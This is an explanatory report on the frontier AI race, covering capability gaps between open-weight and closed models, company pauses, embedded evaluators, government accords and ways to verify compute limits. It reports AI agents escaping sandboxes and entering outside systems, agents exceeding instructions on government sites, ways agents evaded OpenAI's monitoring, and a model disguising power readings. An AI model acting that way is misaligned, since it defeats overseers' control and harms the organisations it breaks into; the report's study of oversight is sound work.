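The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. American intelligence agencies warned that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was apparently four, and the United States already had more. Kennedy's government still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own.

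The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and some of the physicists who warned the American government had fled from Hitler and knew how able their former colleagues were. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest research programme. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on at full speed, though one of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left because his reason for joining no longer applied.

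Better intelligence came too late to prevent either race, and it did not stop them. By then the programmes had budgets, staff and other purposes. A government that speeds up its AI work out of fear of a rival could decide at the start what evidence would make it slow down, and who would look for it.

The United States fell behind in supersonic airliners, but the gap did not matter. Britain and France were already flying Concorde, and the Soviet Union its Tu-144, when the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971. Supporters had warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Concorde turned out to be noisy and expensive and used a lot of fuel, and only 14 ever entered airline service. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing laid off thousands of workers, which hurt Seattle, but it went on to sell large numbers of its slower 747.

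Frontier AI is unlikely to fail commercially as Concorde did, since it already earns its makers tens of billions of dollars a year. But a particular race within AI might, if a company spends a fortune to be first with a slightly better model that few customers need.

### How far behind the followers are

Several groups now test how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the best closed models, which only their makers can run. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to May 2026, it looked for the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested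 hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later measurement of the same skill.

| Test | Models that are behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| CAISI, five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
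| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The results depend heavily on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so no developer could have trained for those. The forum post *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may make them perform worse.

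Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. The percentage gap shrinks when tests become too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of university mathematics contest problems, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Based on all the tests, if GPT-5.5 would solve a task nine times out of ten, DeepSeek would solve it about four times out of ten.

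How the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compared with American models depended on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it ranked above leading American models at building websites and apps. A week after its release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's software, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20. This difference matters to a defence ministry, even if a company choosing a coding assistant can reasonably ignore it.

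The gap in released models is roughly four to eight months, with no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general gap had grown slightly from an earlier average of three months. The leading companies do not release some of their strongest models, so their actual lead is probably longer.

For most users, a delay of this length does little harm, and waiting brings lower prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Such fast diffusion is less welcome when the skill is dangerous. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed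 models before anyone can download a similar model and strip out its safeguards. If a slowdown at the frontier lengthened this period, even countries without frontier models would be safer.

### When the leader holds the follower back

The gap also depends on what the leader does to maintain it. Chinese companies had been getting around limits on chip imports by using advanced chips in data centres abroad, but the United States restricted this in November 2026. Meanwhile, American companies were making distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures together were delaying major Chinese models, including GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

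Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a 12-month cycle, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average gap to the frontier would therefore grow by about three months, if each release came as close to the frontier as before. The gap would grow further if Moonshot also had too few chips to train models as large as its rivals'.

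Three more months would substantially widen a gap of four to eight months and give the United States more room to slow down alone. But widening the gap confirms the Chinese government's suspicion that the United States means to keep it behind, and gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which would eventually weaken the controls. In Stafford and Trager's model, widening the gap can make a deal easier or harder, depending on how wide the gap already is.

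### Could a few months become decisive?

Being six months behind has been tolerable because AI has improved at a fairly steady pace. Recursive self-improvement could change that even if the gap stayed at six months. Suppose the follower reaches each level of capability exactly six months after the leader, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader is at the end of each doubling, depending on whether each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the same time, or 50% longer.

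| Doublings the leader has completed | Each takes half as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes half as long again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the first column, better AI speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. The leader completes its fifth doubling after about 23 months, before the follower completes its second. For a short time, the leader might be able to break into the follower's computers or design weapons the follower cannot counter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei extends this kind of fear to a country's own rulers, since such rapid progress could let someone seize power by surprise.

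The first column is open to doubt for good reasons. Easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement may need much more research, as in the third column. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. If chips are the bottleneck, the side with more of them will pull ahead whether or not it started first. The follower can also catch up faster by stealing a model or copying a published idea.

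Even a large lead in software takes time to turn into power over other countries, because factories, weapons and trained soldiers do not double every few weeks. During the American monopoly on atomic bombs, the Soviet Union still imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American government did not want to start another war, and at first it had few bombs. An AI lead might be easier to use because a cyberattack kills fewer people than an atomic bomb and is easier to deny.

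Nobody knows which column is right, and the measured gaps cannot be used to find out, because they come from a period when people still did much of the research. Copying would also be harder in the dangerous case where a company's AI was rapidly improving itself, because distillation requires access to the new models and the company would have strong reason to keep them private. The case for treating a small lead as harmless is therefore strong for today's AI but much weaker for AI that does most of its own research. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, limits would be easier to agree on before that point.

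### Countries outside the frontier

Most governments have to decide whom to depend on and for what, not whether to race or slow down. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), James Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's ministry of development, warns that such countries could supply data, energy, minerals and customers while a few foreign companies keep the gains. Countries that export office services could lose jobs whether or not they adopt AI themselves.

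One answer is to build shared computing centres. The European Union plans several "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips for companies and researchers to use. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, one centre could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is about 50 times the computation used to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and a little over half of that used to train xAI's Grok 4. A tenth of one centre would therefore be enough to train a respectable open-weight model. Europe could train and run models there under its own laws, but it would still depend on American chip designs and Taiwanese factories, and it would need researchers who can use the machines well.

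Open-weight models are cheaper and available now. A health ministry that adapts one can keep patients' records on its own computers, and nobody can later alter or withdraw its copy. But the ministry cannot be sure of getting the next version. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and they could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or because the Chinese government told them to. The ministry also has to provide its own safeguards, since the developer cannot monitor a copy it does not run.

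A third approach is to secure a guarantee of access to the best closed models. This offers the most capability for the least investment, but the guarantee depends on the government behind it. In June 2026, according to Görgen, a US executive order pulled a frontier model from the world market "with the stroke of a pen". No contract with an American company would protect a customer from such an order. A treaty with the US government might, especially if it required a long notice period and let the customer keep running an older model in its own data centre. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has proposed an international forum, led by Washington, that would give access to countries that follow its standards. Members would get good models but would have little say if the standards changed.

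Countries can also join forces. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Membership gives countries a voice on AI rules but keeps them close to China. A coalition of middle powers without either superpower would be more independent. It would also have something to bargain with, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make machines, materials and memory that the chip industry can hardly do without.

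Airbus, which France and Germany set up in 1970, is an encouraging example of what such a coalition can build, but it took more than thirty years to deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing. A joint frontier laboratory would have to catch up faster. A coalition could more quickly set up shared work on adapting open models to its members' languages and testing them for safety, which many small countries cannot afford to do alone.

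## What AI companies and governments have done so far

Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised to stop work that becomes too dangerous, and one has withdrawn its promise. In the second half of 2026, two of them slowed down for weeks at a time. Governments have mostly issued statements. This short record is the only direct evidence of how restraint holds up under competition in AI.

AI companies and governments have issued statements, taken voluntary steps and made binding rules, which differ in how hard they are to undo. Statements require almost nothing of their signers. Voluntary steps change what a company does, but the company can reverse them whenever it likes. Binding rules carry penalties, but hardly any so far limit how fast a company may develop AI.

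### Promises to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish such policies. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

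Most of the 16 companies went on to publish a policy. But each chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its new policy relies on roadmaps and reports instead of a hard stop, according to the essay *The Voluntary Brake*. The essay argues that when a company finds a safety problem while a rival is already moving ahead, the company's own policy has authority only if someone outside the company can make it stop, however sincere the company is.

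A promise to pause has little effect on a company until its models are dangerous enough to trigger it, so the promise is tested only late, when the company would give up the most by stopping. Fifteen other companies had made a similar promise in Seoul, but nobody could check that they would keep it, and Anthropic could not assume that its rivals would stop if it did. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but rivals and governments can hardly rely on that, since only Anthropic knows what it believes.

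### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered computer systems without permission. The breach at Hugging Face was the best known. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to Mascellino.

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company runs it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

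By 11 September, Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day, and other industry leaders quickly agreed with it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that this consensus followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and dire warning about the danger to humanity.

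Later that month OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

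OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour more of a concern. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

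These steps paused some kinds of training at OpenAI for less than four weeks and delayed a product by perhaps a month. The training pauses may have hurt the company less than they seem to, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Altman also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

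OpenAI paused in response to its own failures, so the pauses are not evidence that restraint spreads from one company to another. They do suggest that a frontier company can stop for a week or two and remain at the frontier. The pauses did not change OpenAI's commercial direction, and on 29 September, during the second one, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Basu adds that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

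A company that stops only after an incident needs a rule for when to start again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, goes further by proposing that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Such a requirement would be a better trigger for a pause than an accident, though OpenAI would still be judging its own safety argument unless outsiders could reject it.

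### Evaluators inside the companies

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The two companies' actions since then are the best test so far of whether one company's restraint leads others to show restraint too.

Anthropic took about a month to start giving independent evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and some of its internal tools. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

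The case for this arrangement is that testing only the finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also cause damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor, and the risk depends partly on whether the company monitors everything the model does. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

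*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publishing.

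Gyges wrote a month before the team started work, and METR's reports since then have been critical. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, but outsiders cannot see some of the evidence for its criticism.

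METR's work at OpenAI led the company to monitor more of its training. Two researchers, one of them from METR, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator with no power to impose penalties can evidently get a fault fixed, at least when the fix does not require the company to slow down.

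On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI thus adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's step, perhaps as much because of the accord as because of Anthropic's example.

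### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in research on more capable ones. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January and moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

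Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had begun trading on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. The rise is some evidence against the common claim that a listed company cannot slow down because its shareholders would not accept it, but it does not prove that investors like caution. One day's price can move for many reasons, newly listed shares are especially volatile, and investors may have thought six weeks would make little difference.

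Lifland thinks his group's estimate of two to three days for the training delay is slightly too low, but he expects a longer delay from the 14-day wait, which would apply to every new generation of models. If Anthropic kept up this wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work would be automated about four weeks later.

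Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table shows their results for the 14-day wait and for the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require at first.

| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay to superintelligence | Delay divided by length of wait |
|---|---|---|
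| 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 |

The delay is much shorter than the number of generations would suggest, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström's total of 84 days for six generations was therefore too generous to Anthropic, although he meant it to be harsh. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's. Both estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide.

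Anthropic is also slowing down from a much faster pace. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. To return to that earlier pace by pausing, Anthropic would have to stop for six months of every year.

The 14-day wait may still be useful practice, since a company that has managed it will find a 60-day wait easier.

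### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of a race to the top relies on publishing safety methods, which other companies can adopt, and on recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

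The theory fits some of the record. Other companies wrote safety policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI brought in outside assessors. These practices were cheap, easy to announce and useful in recruiting. Slowing down is different because a rival gains by not doing the same. Customers who want the most capable model will buy it from whoever has it, even if job candidates may prefer a careful company.

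Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a company that stays ahead has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is close to fatal because Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Amodei writes that a company can still have a good influence on others from second place, though a weaker one, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to race for first.

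He has a smaller worry about the job candidates. People who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices matter to them, so other companies may get a false impression of what recruits care about. That would make the race to the top partly an accident, though not a harmful one.

The critics' case is harder to test than Amodei's, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. However, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause counts against Amodei's theory. For more than two years Anthropic had the industry's best-known commitment to stop, but the other companies copied the document without that commitment. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the withdrawal as one of its reasons.

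### What governments have done

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways.
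- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The layers resemble how banks and large public companies manage financial risk, and they might catch faults like the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke as if the matter were settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord's text, laws may eventually make sense.

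Companies that disagree about safety signed the same accord, which Amodei's essays had not achieved. They could all sign because it did not require any of them to slow down, which Huang, for example, had opposed less than three weeks earlier.

#### Binding measures

The US government can act much faster when it chooses to. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's too. The 20-day removal was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and the companies had no say in the government's decisions. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones.

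Existing laws mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act has similar requirements. The binding measures that do slow frontier development are American controls on chip exports, which slow China but leave the United States free to keep racing.

#### Washington and Beijing

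American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted.

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw this as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

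A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a disaster. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would need to find out quickly whether the American government had sent it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles. But a hotline does not slow an arms race or the development of AI.

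The next meeting did not bring the two governments visibly closer to a slowdown. On 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons with Putin in Shenzhen. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect the same day, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bloomberg also reported that day that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

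#### Wider declarations

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

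Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A Secretary-General can draw attention to a problem but cannot make the United States or China accept a limit. The November 2027 deadline at least gives people a date when they can judge the result.

### How to tell whether restraint spreads

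The table sorts the main steps by kind.

| Step | Kind | Cost to those who took it | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Statement | Very low | 16 companies signed together; most published policies |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Voluntary | Under four weeks of some training | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, for its own reasons |
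| OpenAI withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | About a month's delay to a product | No clear case |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Staff time and unwelcome findings | Partly, by OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Statement | Low | Six companies signed together |
| US–China incident channel | Statement | Very low | Both governments agreed to it |
| Paris Call | Statement | Very low | The US, China, Google and Meta stayed out |
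| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary | Two weeks with an older model, each time | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary | Six weeks, and over 100 staff moved | Too early to tell |

Rivals have most readily matched the steps that demanded little of them. A sceptic would predict this, and we can't infer from it whether they would match a step that demanded a lot.

Good evidence that Anthropic's example influences its rivals would be a rival slowing down after Anthropic did, without an incident of its own, a law or a presidential request. Otherwise both companies may be responding to the same scare, as most of the industry was in September. The rival would also have to give up something it plainly wanted. If Google, for example, announced a 30-day wait before using its next model for research, and an embedded evaluator confirmed that Google kept to the wait while a competitor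 was about to release a model, Anthropic's example would have achieved something competition alone would not.

Evidence could also emerge that restraint backfires. A competitor might bring forward its own training run to take advantage of Anthropic's six weeks, or hire the researchers who would rather work on capabilities. Anthropic might make up the lost time by training a larger model in January. Outsiders might not see any of this, since companies do not usually announce when they start a training run. Embedded evaluators at several companies could compare the dates, if their contracts allowed it.

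The most informative case for an agreement between states would be a Chinese company that held back a competitive model on safety grounds while it still had the chips to train the next one. The US government would then have some reason to think its rival might keep to a bargain. A delay caused by a lack of chips would show only that export controls work, and the rival would probably speed up as soon as it could get more chips.

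## Whether compliance can be checked

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he does not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. To settle that doubt, each country would have to find out four things about the other: where its advanced chips are, how much computing they do, whether they are training new models or serving existing ones, and what its researchers are working on. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order, from large data centres, most of which governments can already find, to new research ideas, which no instrument can detect.

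### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make the chips frontier AI needs. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Auditors stationed in a handful of factories could therefore record each new chip and track it to its buyer. For chips already sold, they would use records from manufacturers and from designers such as Nvidia.

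The AI Futures Project estimated for Plan A that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about the group's work, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

American export controls give some idea of how well chip tracking works when one government does not cooperate. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to that of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting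 $2.5 billion worth of chips.

Three per cent is twice the loss Plan A expects, but smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Dealers can sell them legally inside China, and reporters have found dozens of these dealers. Some of the chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors would visit under an agreement.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* independently guesses that 5% of China's compute might stay hidden. It notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons, such as tanks and warheads, had a typical error of 15%, and that chips are probably easier to count. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the hidden chips would be a little under 0.5% of the world total. The AI Futures Project's range, for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips starting a year before a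 deal, is 0.1% to 1.4%. The two estimates agree fairly well, though both are judgements rather than measurements.

Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and utilities know how much electricity it draws. Smaller sites are harder to find. One public map, based on satellite images and other open sources, covered only about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, though intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

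Chips could also report their own position. A chip would answer a signed message from a computer at a known place, and a fast enough reply would prove the chip was nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and answered from elsewhere.

However good the methods are, a country cannot prove to inspectors that it has no data centres beyond the ones it shows them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main challenges. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to reduce the problem by banning any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors who found a larger group elsewhere would have proof of a violation without having to work out what the chips were for.

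### Measuring how much they do

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that a chip count gives the most computing a site could do, which is well above what it usually does. If an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 10,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a month. Even at 40% of that, the site could train a model ten times larger than the draft treaty allows. The count therefore shows that the site needs watching, but not whether it is breaking the rules.

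Electricity meters can help check compliance because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. A complete shutdown would therefore be the easiest limit to check. Sensors can also record moment-to-moment changes in power use, which differ between kinds of work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes early work on classifying workloads this way. The readings are coarse, but this means they reveal few secrets.

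Power readings can also be faked. In one experiment, an AI model rearranged a real training run so that a graph of the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Power readings are therefore poor evidence of what a site is computing, though they are good evidence that it is busy.

### Training or serving

Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates to it, while chips serving customers mostly receive and send text. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the fast cables between racks of servers carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while serving text takes about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. An agreement could require removing the fast cables and limiting each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. Sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take nearly four months instead of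 2.5 seconds.

That sounds decisive, but some kinds of training need far less communication. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model and scoring the results, which looks a lot like serving. The post argues that the prototypes available when it appeared would hardly slow training at all, and that inspectors would need at least one of three stronger checks:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computing a site does
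- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running a sample of the site's outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of its traffic could carry anything hidden (prototypes allowed about 1%).

According to a later, more optimistic addition to the post, re-running and a memory-based version of the first check should be workable, with prototypes expected within months.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how re-running could work between two governments that expect each other to cheat:

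1. Devices on the network cables copy everything that enters or leaves the servers.
2. They turn each record into a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the record. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching records into a sealed environment on the site. If the owner has altered a record, it no longer matches its hash.
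4. Machines in that environment repeat the work and report only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the declared model produced the recorded answer.

Random sampling reduces the work of inspection. Suppose a site runs a million jobs a day and inspectors rerun 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 3,000 of the jobs differ from what the owner declared, the inspectors have a 95% chance of catching at least one that day. If only ten differ each day, the chance is 1% a day but 97% over a year. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once.

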